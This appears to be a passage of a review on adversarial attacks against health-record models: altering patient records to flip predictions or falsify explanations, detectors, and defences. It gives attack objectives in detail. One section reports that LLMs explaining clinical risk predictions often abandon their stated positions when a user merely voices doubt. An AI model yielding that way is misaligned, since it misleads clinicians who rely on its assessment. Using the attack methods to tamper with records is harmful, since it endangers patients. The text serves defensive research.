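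Without a shared standard, researchers can call quite large changes small. In *TabAttackBench*, He, Ouyang and colleagues use a loan application to illustrate a "minor yet realistic" attack. The attack almost doubles the loan, from 2,384 to 4,606 German marks, which a loan officer would surely notice. It also lengthens the term from 24 to 31.3 months and lowers the applicant's age from 64 to 58.6.

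### Counting the changes or adding them up

The simplest measure is the number of entries changed, called the L0 norm. It suits codes, because a code is either present or absent. An L-infinity budget of 3% wouldn't let the attacker change any code, and a budget of 100% would allow changes to all of them. The L1 norm gives the same number as L0 for codes, because every change has size 1.

Counting changed entries treats them all as equally important. Removing a code for nausea and adding one for a heart attack each count as one change, as does lowering a sodium level from 140 mmol/L to 110, which would be a medical emergency. How much a count matters also depends on the table's size. Ten changes affect most of the columns in a 16-column table but only about 1% of the entries in Sun and colleagues' grid. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) therefore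 compares counts only between attacks on the same dataset.

For measurements, L1, the sum of the absolute changes, is more informative. He et al. measure each change in standard deviations, as we did for the sepsis patient's record. However, this scale reflects differences between people, so a change can be small on it but large for someone whose results are normally steady.

### Normal variation in a blood test

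Laboratories already have a way to decide whether a patient's result has really changed. Two results from a stable patient differ because the measurement is imprecise and because the body's chemistry fluctuates around a set point. Laboratories express each source of variation as a standard deviation in per cent of the result, CVₐ for measurement error and CVᵢ for within-person variation. They combine the two in the reference change value, the smallest difference that this variation is unlikely to explain:

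RCV = √2 × Z × √(CVₐ² + CVᵢ²)

Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and the formula includes √2 because both results vary. Some laboratories use the resulting value in delta checks, which compare a new result with the patient's previous one and flag large differences.

Attacks on images are usually allowed to change each pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 3.1% of its range. Published figures for variation in blood tests are percentages of the patient's own result, so comparing the two requires assuming a result and a range for the dataset. The table assumes ranges of 125 to 155 mmol/L for sodium, 0.3 to 3.3 mg/dL for creatinine and 50 to 250 mg/dL for glucose. The variation figures come from *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*.

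| Test and result | 3.1% of the range | Measurement error (1 SD) | Within-person variation (1 SD) | Reference change value (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium, 140 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 4.7 |
| Creatinine, 1.5 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Glucose, 120 | 6.3 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 20 |

On these assumptions, the image budget is about one standard deviation of normal within-person variation for all three tests, and well below the difference a laboratory would treat as real (the reference change value). But the result depends heavily on the range. If the analyst keeps extreme values and the highest creatinine in the dataset is 15.3 mg/dL, the same 3.1% is 0.47 mg/dL, which exceeds the reference change value. Basing the budget on within-person variation instead of the range would keep it from depending on the most extreme values in the dataset.

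The published figures also differ between sources. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* gives a 99% reference change value of 19% for creatinine, compared with 27% in the source for the table, because it uses lower figures for both kinds of variation. Illness can increase variation too. *Medium-term biological variation of sodium, potassium and chloride in whole blood* compared 18 stable dialysis patients with 26 healthy people over 12 weeks and found more variation in the patients for most measurements. A patient with sepsis has no stable set point, so figures from healthy people are probably too strict for her.

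A limit on how much each test result can change also doesn't stop an attacker from changing many results at once. Suppose he shifts the results of 19 independent tests by one standard deviation of normal variation each. The overall size of this change, measured by the L2 norm, is typical of ordinary fluctuation in 19 tests. Only its direction is unusual, because he chose it to exploit the model, and a doctor who doesn't know the model can't recognise that direction as suspicious.

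### Values that have to agree with one another

A change can be small in every entry and still produce an impossible record. Body mass index is calculated from height and weight, so an attacker who changes the weight has to recalculate the index. Other links are only statistical. Creatinine and urea nitrogen usually rise together, so a record in which one rises and the other falls is less plausible.

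He and colleagues measure this with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between features. For a change δ and a covariance matrix Σ, it is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). Suppose the two kidney tests have a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 0.1 standard deviations gives a distance of 0.10. Raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 standard deviations gives 0.45, although the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms are unchanged.

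The attack on the two-test decision tree in the previous section has to lower creatinine and raise urea nitrogen, which is the less plausible kind of change. Even so, a distance of 0.45 is far below 2.4, the usual 95% threshold for an outlier with two features, so correlations don't make changes this small detectable.

Medical facts often determine which codes belong together. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues give two examples of codes that are close neighbours in the coding system but shouldn't appear together: type I and type II diabetes, and an open and a closed fracture of the same bone. They therefore consider a neighbouring code for their attack only if at least 75% of patients with the original code also have the neighbour.

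This rule makes sense for additions but is less convincing for replacements, because the new code doesn't have to coexist with the one it replaces. A record that lists type I diabetes instead of type II may be wrong but coherent, and a clerk could easily make that mistake.

### Does having fewer values protect a record?

Sun and colleagues' grid for a patient's record has 19 × 48 = 912 values, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. As derived earlier, if a single neuron's weights are equal and have a fixed L2 norm, the effect of moving every value by ε grows with the square root of the number of values. The square roots are about 30 and 388, so the same ε changes the neuron's output about 13 times less for the record than for the image.

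This is only suggestive, partly because a single neuron can't change the ranking of its gradients at all. Training also doesn't hold the norm of the weights fixed, and a model with fewer inputs may give each one more weight. Training doesn't spread the weights evenly either. Sun and colleagues found that their attack mostly changed recent hours, which suggests their model relied on those most.

The size of change allowed may also differ between records and photographs. If clinicians would accept changes of 10% of the range in a record, compared with 3% in a photograph, the factor of 13 falls to about 4.

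For codes, by contrast, a longer list would make the model harder to attack under a limit on the number of changes. If the weights are equal and their L2 norm is 1, each of d codes has a weight of 1/√d, so changing k codes shifts the neuron's input by at most k/√d. Ten changes can therefore shift it by up to 1.0 with 100 codes, but only 0.1 with 10,000. A longer list may not help if a few codes carry most of the weight, as may well be the case in clinical models.

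### What attacks on predictions have achieved

Researchers have attacked the predictions of health-record models since at least 2018, and their results show how much of a record an attacker has to alter to affect a model.

Sun and colleagues trained an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step, to predict death in hospital from 37,559 of their grids. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor, was 0.91. The attack minimises

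max(score of current class − score of other class, −κ) + λ‖δ‖₁

The first term pushes the record towards the other class, and κ, normally zero, sets how far past the boundary it should go. The second term penalises the total change. After each step, the algorithm resets any value that has moved by less than λ, so most of the grid stays unchanged. Sun and colleagues wanted few changes because altering many entries at once could make the record indicate a disease the patient doesn't have. They ran the attack with several values of λ and chose the result with the best balance between the largest change and the share of values changed.

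Changing about 27 of a patient's 912 values (3%), each by less than 0.15 of its range, made the model predict death for more than half of the patients it had correctly predicted to survive. With the ranges assumed above, 0.15 is 4.5 mmol/L for sodium, 0.45 mg/dL for creatinine and 30 mg/dL for glucose. The sodium change is just within its reference change value, but the creatinine and glucose changes are about 1.5 times theirs. These are upper limits, so many of the actual changes may have been smaller.

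Turning a predicted death into a predicted survival was harder than the reverse, and the training procedure may partly explain why. Only 11% of the patients died, but Sun and colleagues trained the model on equal numbers of deaths and survivals. Among the patients it predicted would die, 59% survived. A model that predicts death so readily probably places many survivors close to the decision boundary.

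They wanted to find measurements in which a small error would matter most, so they placed no strict medical constraints on the changes. Sodium and the carbon dioxide level in the blood ranked highest for attacks that pushed the prediction towards death, and creatinine and sodium for attacks that pushed it towards survival. Sodium's high rank in both directions is a little worrying, because the body keeps it within narrow limits.

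*Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (2019) introduced LAVA, an attack on models that read a patient's history over time. LAVA uses a saliency map and the model's attention weights to choose which entries to change, and it is designed to change as few as possible. For models with attention, it reduced the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.5 to 0.08. A perfect model scores 1 on this measure, and random guessing scores about the share of patients who have the outcome. The attack also shows that an explanation can help an attacker find the entries that matter.

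*SurvAttack* works without access to the model's weights. It targets models that predict how long a patient has before acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. For each code in the record, the attack tests removing it or adding a related one, and scores each option by how much it changes the prediction and how similar the record remains to the original. It makes the best-scoring changes first, and whenever it removes a code, it also checks whether to replace it. It stops when the prediction has moved far enough or the similarity falls below 0.90.

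The attack targeted 3,549 of the 77,809 patients in the dataset. The concordance index is the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order, so 0.5 is chance. The attack reduced the index of a model called CoxCC from 0.71 to 0.08, while random changes to the codes reduced it only to 0.64.

Part of this collapse comes from how the attack uses the true outcomes. It shortens the predicted time for every patient with no recorded kidney injury, and then tries to lengthen it for those who had one, so that the model ranks the two groups in reverse order. When the test included only patients with a recorded injury, CoxCC's index fell from 0.55 to 0.46. The model ranked those patients little better than chance even before the attack.

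The changes weren't always small. In the published case study, the attack made 11 changes to a record of 44 codes (two removals, four replacements and five additions), which shortened the predicted time by 28%. One replacement swapped a barbiturate for a benzodiazepine, both of which are sedatives. The most frequently added diagnosis was a heart attack, which appeared in 12.4% of all the attacks. Adding one is a major change to a patient's medical history.

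The similarity score for the case study was nevertheless 0.96. To calculate this score, Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues use a neural network to turn each record into a list of numbers, then take the cosine of the angle between the two lists. In principle, this is better than a simple count, because some codes are more informative about a patient than others. But the network learned its representation by predicting survival times, and nothing in the calculation ensures that a doctor would agree with the score.

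### Do the altered records look like real ones?

Itzhakev and colleagues tested attacks on an intensive-care dataset of 83,978 patients and asked whether the altered rows still resembled real patients. A domain expert chose which features the attacker could change, 45 of the 74 in each row. For some features that depend on others, such as the diagnosis group in a severity score, they trained regression models to predict a value consistent with the rest of the altered row.

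They then used an isolation forest to look for implausible rows. This method splits the data at random points, and a row that takes few splits to separate from the rest is probably unusual. They compared each altered row only with real patients in its new predicted class. A row whose prediction changed from "survives" to "dies" might look normal among all patients but odd among those who died.

The attacks targeted four tree-based models, using a set of 1,000 patients. Two of the attacks, boundary and HopSkipJump, query the model repeatedly. The others compute their changes on a substitute neural network and then try the altered record on the real model.

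| Attack | Success | Flagged as anomalous | Queries per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 99–100% | 95–97% | 900–3,500 |
| HopSkipJump | 98–99% | 20–30% | about 120,000 |
| Substitute network, random features | 8–21% | 50–65% | 1 |
| Substitute network, important features | 16–49% | below 30% | 1 |

The isolation forest flagged only about 3 to 4% of unaltered rows. The boundary attack therefore succeeds almost every time but produces rows that a simple check would usually catch. HopSkipJump is much harder to detect, but it needs about 120,000 queries for one patient, which a hospital could notice in other ways. An autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct normal rows, caught 50 to 78% of the boundary attack's rows and rarely more than 15% of HopSkipJump's. A row that passes these checks may still be medically impossible, because both methods learn from the data and have no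 built-in rules about physiology.

He and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a benchmark of five attacks on eleven datasets, some from healthcare. Attacks with an L-infinity budget succeeded more often, while those that minimise the L2 norm produced more realistic rows.

Itzhakev and colleagues also checked whether the altered rows had unusual explanations. They flagged a row if any feature's SHAP value lay outside the range for real training patients with the same predicted class. This caught at most 6.5% of the altered rows under any attack for random forest and XGBoost, but up to 22% for LightGBM and 29% for gradient boosting. A wrong prediction can therefore come with an explanation that looks ordinary for that prediction.

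But this check is very lenient, because the range runs from the lowest to the highest SHAP value among thousands of patients. Lactate could drop from first place to last in one patient's list while its SHAP value stayed within that range. The check also doesn't compare the patient's explanation before and after the change, which is what matters for an explanation attack.

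## Have explanations of health-record models been attacked, and what happened?

Razmi, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretation Attacks and Defenses on Predictive Models Using Electronic Health Records*, altered patients' records and moved the models' explanations towards a chosen target without changing the predicted class. They believe this was the first explanation attack on models that read health records as sequences. It is less clear how large the changes to the records were, and how much of the effect was simple arithmetic.

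They used the intensive care stays from MIMIC-III that Sun and colleagues had prepared for their prediction attack, with 19 measurements over 48 hours. The patient died in 3,177 of these stays and survived in 30,344. The task was to predict death in hospital, although the paper labels its example explanation as a prediction of heart failure. The first author's dissertation, *Defensive Machine Learning Techniques for Countering Adversarial Attacks* (Razmi Marani, 2023), describes the same experiments and adds two useful numbers.

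The model under attack was RETAIN, short for "reverse time attention". Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) designed it to be nearly as easy to interpret as logistic regression and as accurate as other recurrent networks, such as LSTMs. It reads a patient's history backwards, so recent visits tend to receive more attention, as they would from a doctor. The researchers tested it on 14 million visits by 263,000 patients.

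Razmi and colleagues trained their own version on 80% of the stays. Its AUC was 0.92. Its accuracy was 86%, lower than the roughly 91% that a model would achieve by always predicting survival. The reported F1 score, which balances missed deaths against false alarms, was 0.57. If the test set had the same share of deaths as the whole dataset, these figures imply that about 60% of the patients the model predicted would die survived. The attack had to preserve the model's predictions, whether they were right or wrong.

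### How RETAIN calculates a contribution

RETAIN multiplies each hour's 19 measurements by a table of learned weights to get 128 numbers, called an embedding. It then adds up the embeddings of all the hours, using attention weights to decide how much each hour and each part of its embedding should count. The contribution of measurement k in hour i is

ωᵢₖ = αᵢ · W(βᵢ ⊙ Eₖ) · xᵢₖ

Here xᵢₖ is the measurement, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, αᵢ is the attention weight for the hour, and βᵢ is a list of 128 attention weights for the parts of the hour's embedding. Eₖ holds the embedding weights for measurement k, W converts the result into a class score, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

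The 912 contributions add up to the model's score, apart from a constant. If the attention weights stay fixed, the factor multiplying xᵢₖ is the slope of the score with respect to that measurement, so RETAIN's contribution is gradient times input. This makes it closely related to the gradient methods used on images. Razmi and colleagues emphasise that their attack works on explanations that don't rely on gradients, but that is true only of how RETAIN computes them.

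Multiplying by xᵢₖ also means that a patient's blood pressure would get a contribution of zero if it were the lowest in the dataset, because the value 0 stands for the lowest measurement. The low pressure could still have changed the prediction through the attention weights, but the explanation would attribute that effect to other measurements.

### The attack on RETAIN

Like Dombrowski and colleagues with their photographs, Razmi and colleagues choose a complete target explanation and search for an input that produces it. They suggest borrowing the explanation of another patient, or using the average explanation of patients in the other class. A patient whom the model expects to die could then have an explanation typical of survivors. In the notation used here, the search minimises

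loss = p · ‖ω(x + δ) − ω†‖ + γ · ‖δ‖₁ + q · max(0, s′ − s)

where ω† is the target explanation, s is the score of the original class, and s′ is the highest score of any other class. The first term brings the explanation closer to the target. The second penalises the total change to the record. Razmi and colleagues chose the L1 norm because many cells in the grid are zero or filled in, and because equal changes to different measurements don't matter equally. The third term is zero as long as the original class has the highest score, and grows once another class overtakes it.

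Changing RETAIN's explanation easily changes its prediction too, since the contributions add up to the score. The attack therefore has a rule for restoring the class:

1. Take a step that reduces the loss, starting with p = q = 1.
2. If the predicted class flips, halve p and double q, and repeat until the original class returns.
3. Take ten more steps with these weights to get away from the boundary, then reset both to 1.
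4. If q passes a preset limit without restoring the class, give up on this record.

After five flips in a row, q is 1,024 times as large as p, so the search gives almost no weight to the explanation until it has restored the original class. The attack runs for up to 1,000 rounds. Among the versions with the original class, it returns the one whose explanation is closest to the target. Razmi and colleagues don't report how many records the attack failed on.

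Under this rule, the search keeps crossing the boundary and coming back, so the final record often has the original class but a much less confident prediction. A detector that checks the scores could notice the drop, and so could a doctor who reads the risk. Razmi and colleagues tried two replacements for the third term. The "KL attack" penalises any difference between the old and new scores, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The "confident attack" requires the original class to lead by a margin of 0.8.

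With two classes, a lead of 0.8 before softmax corresponds to a probability of 69%. The confident attack therefore wouldn't change our sepsis patient's risk of 71% very much, but a patient's predicted risk could fall from 99% to 69% without penalty. Of the three versions, only the KL attack is designed to keep the displayed risk the same.

### Three measures for explanations over time

Ordinary top-k overlap ignores whether a feature raised or lowered the score and treats all 912 contributions as one list. Razmi and colleagues propose three alternatives.

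Signed top-k overlap counts a feature only if it is among the k largest contributions both before and after the attack and keeps its sign. For example, the top three contributions might be lactate (+0.8), heart rate (+0.5) and sodium (−0.4) before the attack, and lactate (+0.7), sodium (+0.6) and creatinine (+0.3) after it. Lactate and sodium are in both lists, but only lactate counts, because sodium now raises the predicted risk of death instead of lowering it.

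The second measure, which they call asymmetrical, compares the top k measurements within each hour and then takes a weighted sum over the hours. The weights can come from medical knowledge or from the model. To get them from the model, they average each hour's total contribution over 100 unaltered records, which gives the last few hours most of the weight.

The third is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount moved times the distance. They calculate it for each of the 19 measurements and add up the results. Moving lactate's importance from hour 47 to hour 48 should count as a small change, whereas top-k overlap would treat it as a complete loss. But the usual definition compares non-negative amounts with equal totals, and the paper doesn't explain how it handles RETAIN's contributions, which can be negative. Common software,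 given two lists of contributions, compares the values and ignores their order, which would remove the timing information that the Wasserstein distance is meant to capture here.

For each measure, the reported result is the altered explanation's similarity to the target divided by its similarity to the original explanation. A ratio above 1 means that the altered explanation is closer to the target than to the original. For the Wasserstein measure, which is a distance, a ratio below 1 means this. The ratio doesn't show how close either match is. For example, it is 2 if the altered explanation shares eight top features with the target and four with the original, but also if it shares two with the target and one with the original.

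The three versions of the attack performed similarly on these measures, and all did better with a smaller γ, which allows larger changes to the record. Their scores appear only in charts. In the worked example, the contributions of individual measurements moved away from their original values and towards the target in the last hours of the stay.

### Why the detector missed most of the altered records

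RADAR was built to detect prediction attacks on health records. It trains an auto-encoder to reconstruct normal records, then checks for unusual inputs and outputs. On RETAIN, it caught every conventional prediction attack but far fewer explanation attacks. Razmi Marani reports that about two thirds of the altered records went undetected with a well-chosen loss function.

Some of this gap follows from the definitions. A prediction attack has to change the output, so the output check can detect it. An explanation attack is designed to leave the output unchanged, and the confident version does so partly to avoid this check. This leaves the detector with only half of its evidence.

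The input check has a different problem, which is that a few large changes are hard to spot in the total error. If the auto-encoder normally reconstructs each cell with an error of 0.05, the squared errors over 912 cells add up to about 2.3. An attack that changes five cells by 0.3 each adds only about 0.45, which could easily be within the normal variation between patients. A rule based on the largest error in any single cell would probably catch these changes. Neither text gives the share of unaltered records that RADAR flags, so it isn't clear how useful catching the remaining third would be in practice.

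A larger γ also makes the attack harder to detect by keeping the changes smaller, but it weakens the attack. At small γ, the original version often crosses the class boundary, which makes it easier to detect from its outputs than the other two. At large γ, it rarely crosses the boundary and is harder to detect than the KL attack.

### How much of the effect is arithmetic?

An attacker can change RETAIN's contributions either by changing a measurement, which changes that measurement's contribution in proportion, or by using small changes to shift the attention weights. Only the second method resembles the fragility of image networks.

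Suppose that in the last hour, lactate is 0.40 on the rescaled grid and has a multiplier of 2.0, so it contributes 0.80. Heart rate is 0.50 with a multiplier of 1.0, so it contributes 0.50. The table shows two attacks that swap these contributions and leave their total at 1.30.

| Attack | Lactate | Heart rate | Lactate's contribution | Heart rate's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 × 2.00 | 0.50 × 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
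| Change the values | 0.25 × 2.00 | 0.80 × 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Shift the attention | 0.40 × 1.25 | 0.50 × 1.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The first attack raises heart rate by 30% of its range. If the range is 40 to 160 beats per minute, that is an increase of 36 beats, which any nurse would notice. The explanation changes because the record now describes a clinically different patient, with lower lactate and a much faster heart rate. The same attack could change the explanation of a logistic regression. The second attack would be much more worrying, because the patient looks the same and only the model's weighting has changed.

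Razmi and colleagues don't separate the direct effect of changing a measurement from its effect through the attention weights. They could have recalculated the altered record's contributions with the original attention weights and checked how much of the change remained. They describe the changes as sparse but strong, and as largest where a measurement's contribution is already notable, which suggests that the direct effect matters a good deal. An L1 penalty would produce this pattern if the direct effect dominated, because concentrating the changes on the cells with the largest multipliers would alter the contributions most for a given penalty. But the same cells may also have the most influence on the attention weights, so I wouldn't treat this as proof.

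The biggest gap in the evidence is how large the changes were. Sun and colleagues reported how many of the 912 values their prediction attack altered and gave an upper limit for each. Razmi and colleagues show their changes as pictures. For their worked example, the text gives the weight of the size penalty, γ, as 0.5, but the caption gives it as 5. Their average map of changes and their comparison of different values of k come from attacks with no size penalty (γ = 0). They do not relate the changes to measurement error or to normal variation within a patient.

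The attack also edits the finished grid, so it can change filled-in averages in ways that no edit to the underlying record could.

There is also no comparison with random changes of the same size. This comparison matters less here than on ImageNet because the attack aims at a target explanation, but without it we can't tell how sensitive RETAIN's contributions are to ordinary data errors.

These results come from one model and one dataset. The attacker had full access to the model, because the search uses gradient descent even though the explanation doesn't. No clinician looked at the altered records or judged whether the new explanations would mislead anyone. Razmi Marani calls the choice of RETAIN a proof of concept and leaves more advanced attention models to later work. The attack succeeds as a proof of concept, because it shows that someone can search for a record with the same predicted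 class and a chosen explanation, but it doesn't establish that a clinically small change is enough.

### Cleaning the record before explaining it

Razmi and colleagues also tested a defence. They passed the record through an auto-encoder trained on unaltered records and explained the reconstruction instead of the original. The auto-encoder tends to smooth out the isolated jumps that the attack produces.

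They compared the auto-encoder with SmoothGrad, which here averages RETAIN's contributions over 50 noisy copies of the record. The test used 100 records and the confident attack with γ = 0.5. The auto-encoder did better on all three measures, and Razmi Marani reports an advantage of 0.4 on the top-k measure. It is hard to tell how close the explanations came to the originals, because that measure is a ratio and the starting level appears only in a chart.

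SmoothGrad was a weak comparison for the auto-encoder. It adds noise to a measurement and averages the resulting contributions. If the attention weights stay fixed, the noise cancels out and the average is just the contribution of the altered value. SmoothGrad can therefore correct only the part of the attack that works through the attention weights, while the auto-encoder can move the altered value itself back towards normal. That the auto-encoder performed clearly better is another hint that much of the attack worked through the values.

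Razmi and colleagues designed the attack against RETAIN alone and added the auto-encoder afterwards, so the attacker in this test didn't know about the defence. An attacker who did could include it in the search by replacing ω(x + δ) in the loss with ω(R(x + δ)), where R is the auto-encoder's reconstruction. R is a neural network, so the attacker could differentiate through it as easily as through RETAIN. The attacker would then look for changes that survive the reconstruction, perhaps several hours of slightly raised values instead of one spike. The defence's reported gain may shrink considerably against such an attacker.

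The auto-encoder may also worsen explanations for patients whose records nobody has altered. If our sepsis patient's lactate jumps from 2 to 6 in the last hour, that jump is real and is the first thing a doctor needs to see. An auto-encoder that removes isolated spikes could remove this one too. Ruling that out would require comparing explanations of unaltered records with and without the auto-encoder, but the published results concern its effect on attacks.

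### Are attention weights an explanation in the first place?

RETAIN depends on attention, and researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain anything. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this on several kinds of text, including MIMIC-III discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves hospital and which run to about 2,000 words. One task was to decide whether a summary carries a diagnosis code for diabetes, and another was to tell chronic from acute anaemia. The model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions before applying attention.

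The study first compared the attention weights with the simple gradient using Kendall's τ, which measures how often two methods rank a pair of words in the same order. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree half the time. For diabetes, τ averaged 0.47 for summaries classified as negative and 0.38 for those classified as positive, so the methods ranked about 70% of pairs in the same order. For anaemia, it averaged about 0.42. Replacing the BiLSTM with a simple model that processes each word separately raised τ to 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anaemia.

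Recurrence seems to cause the problem, because a BiLSTM applies attention to states that already mix several words, as Jin and colleagues warned. RETAIN partly avoids this. It calculates attention weights with recurrent networks but applies them to embeddings that each come from a single visit or hour, which makes it more like the simple model than the BiLSTM. The contributions it calculates also include the measurement and the output weights. For both reasons, Jain and Wallace's results are a weaker objection to RETAIN than to models that display attention alone.

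In their second test, they checked whether very different attention weights could give nearly the same prediction. For each summary, they searched for the weights farthest from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. They measured distance with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which can't exceed 0.69. For many summaries, the distance was close to that limit.

Diabetes was a partial exception. Moving attention elsewhere usually changed the prediction if the model had classified a summary as diabetic, but almost any weights gave the same prediction if it had classified the summary as not diabetic. Jain and Wallace think that a few words, presumably ones that name the disease, determine the positive predictions. A summary without those words has nothing in particular for the model to attend to, so I'm not surprised that the weights are arbitrary.

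Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that this search sets the weights directly and separately for each text, whereas a real model calculates them with parameters it learned together with all its others. They first checked whether attention improved predictions, and found that it did somewhat. Forcing equal weights on all words lowered the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia.

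They also retrained the model from different random starting points. For summaries of patients without diabetes, the attention weights differed greatly between these runs, even though nobody had tried to make them differ. This makes the extreme alternatives found by Jain and Wallace less remarkable, but it is also a concern for anyone who wants to use the weights as an explanation.

Finally, they trained a whole model to make the same predictions as the original while using different attention weights. They then tested how useful those weights were to a much simpler network, which processes each word separately and has to use the weights it is given. The table shows the simpler network's F1 scores.

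| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 |

For diabetes, the original weights are far more useful than the alternative ones, which supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's view that the original weights carry information about which words matter. For anaemia, the alternative weights are just as good, so this test gives no reason to show a doctor the original weights instead.

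*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) trained such alternative models again. The attention weights changed by 0.464 for diabetes and 0.384 for anaemia, out of a maximum of 0.69, while the predictions changed by only about 0.02.

In all these experiments, the researchers altered the attention weights or the model and left the discharge summary unchanged. These aren't explanation attacks in the sense used here, because someone who can only edit a record can't set the weights directly. But they show that clinical models can make the same prediction with very different weights. If the weights respond strongly to a small edit to the record, that edit would be enough to change the explanation while keeping the prediction the same.

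### Changing a few words in a clinical text

*DARE* (Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard, 2023) describes an attack that edits the input, replacing words in a medical text so that the explanation changes but the predicted labels don't. The attack first calculates which words would shift the attributions most if changed. For each one, a language model trained on medical text proposes replacements that fit the context. The attack tries each replacement, discards any that alter the prediction, and keeps the one that moves the attributions furthest. It stops after changing a set share of the words.

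In one example, a patient reviewing the antidepressant Zoloft writes about not feeling "much better or happier". Replacing "happier" with "anything" did not change the predicted rating or the model's confidence, but many words that had counted in favour of the rating now counted against it. The cosine similarity between the two sets of attributions was −0.32, where 1 means the sets are proportional, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they are opposite.

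Ivankay and colleagues tested three text datasets: patients' drug reviews, cancer research abstracts, and MIMIC-III discharge summaries with their diagnosis codes. A discharge summary usually has several codes, so the attack has to preserve all of them, and the explanation is the sum of their attributions. The table gives the average cosine similarity before and after the attack. "Attacked texts" means the model also trained on texts altered to cause wrong predictions. "Stable attributions" means training also penalised changes in the attributions.

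| Text | Training | Simple gradient | DeepLIFT | Integrated gradients | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | Standard | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Discharge summaries | Attacked texts | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Cancer abstracts | Standard | 0.67 | −0.09 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| Cancer abstracts | Attacked texts | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Cancer abstracts | Stable attributions | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
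| Drug reviews | Standard | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Drug reviews | Attacked texts | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Drug reviews | Stable attributions | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

After the attack on discharge summaries, the integrated gradients explanations bore no resemblance, on average, to the originals. This reverses the ImageNet result, where integrated gradients were the hardest of three methods to attack. The effect varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.37, so some summaries kept a recognisable explanation while others had theirs partly inverted.

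Attention looks much more stable, but its cosine similarity of 0.70 is modest compared with what unrelated weights would score. Attention weights are never negative, so even two unrelated sets have a positive cosine similarity, averaging about 0.5 if the weights follow an exponential distribution.

Training for stable attributions helped most wherever Ivankay and colleagues report it, including with attribution methods other than integrated gradients, the one used in training. They report no results from this training for the discharge summaries, where training on attacked texts did not make integrated gradients more robust. The evidence that either remedy works is therefore weakest for the most clinical of the three datasets. They also note that resisting this attack does not guarantee resistance to a stronger one.

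It is again debatable whether the edits are small. Ivankay and colleagues used a language model trained on medical sentence pairs to measure how similar the edited texts were to the originals. The discharge summaries scored between 0.82 and 0.88 under standard training, compared with about 0.92 for the drug reviews. But in one example the attack changed "sexual dysfunction" to "nerve dysfunction", which is a different side effect to a doctor, and the similarity score was still 0.93. Substituting words that are plausible according to a language model can keep a sentence fluent while changing a fact in it, and no clinician checked the results.

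Even so, this is the best evidence so far that explanations of clinical data can change while the prediction stays the same. It covers four explanation methods, and the similarity score at least measures the edits on a common scale. Discharge summaries are part of the health record, but they are free text, and an attacker can change far more inputs in a model that reads words than in one that reads 19 measurements, so the result may not carry over to tables.

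### Questioning the explanation instead of editing the record

Some newer systems use a large language model to explain a risk prediction in plain language. In 2026, *A Pilot Study on Doubt Robustness of LLMs in Clinical Prediction Explanation* tested how easily users can get such models to abandon their explanations. The researchers gave the models predictions of death in hospital based on MIMIC-III, had them explain the predictions and indicate whether they agreed, and then expressed doubt.

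Models trained mainly to follow instructions often reversed their position. Models trained to reason step by step did so less, but still weren't reliably stable. The language models also relied heavily on the risk prediction they were given, and less on what had actually happened to the patient, so their agreement with a prediction is weak evidence that it is right.

This study shows that an ordinary follow-up question from a sceptical doctor can change an explanation even when the data and the prediction stay the same. It doesn't test an explanation attack as defined here, because nobody altered the patient's record and the explanations were sentences, not feature attributions.

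### Has anyone repeated the attack since 2023?

No study published from 2024 to 2026 appears to have repeated Razmi and colleagues' attack on another model or dataset. None appears to have edited patients' structured records to change their SHAP values, or to change the explanations of a transformer trained on diagnosis codes. These are large gaps, because SHAP is the usual way to explain models trained on clinical tables, and transformers have replaced networks like RETAIN in much health-record research.

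The closest later studies either edit records to change a prediction or attack explanations without editing records. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues edit the codes in a patient's history to change the predicted survival time. *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (2024) targets SHAP by shuffling the model's outputs, leaving the records unchanged. One of its datasets has 520 patient records for predicting diabetes, with age and sex as the protected features. *The Unseen Hand* (2026) develops the same idea with many small, random shuffles, and tests it on data that include a Bangladeshi diabetes dataset. The aim is to make a system look fairer than it is without SHAP revealing the manipulation. That requires control over the system's outputs, which someone who can only edit a patient's record doesn't have.

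Reviews of the field mostly rely on evidence from outside it. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) has a section on attacks against explanations, but many of the methods it lists were designed to change predictions. *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025) says researchers still need to ensure that SHAP is stable under adversarial manipulation. For a short table and a tree model, researchers could begin without a new method by searching the boxes between the trees' thresholds, as described earlier, and asking clinicians which of the resulting records they would accept.

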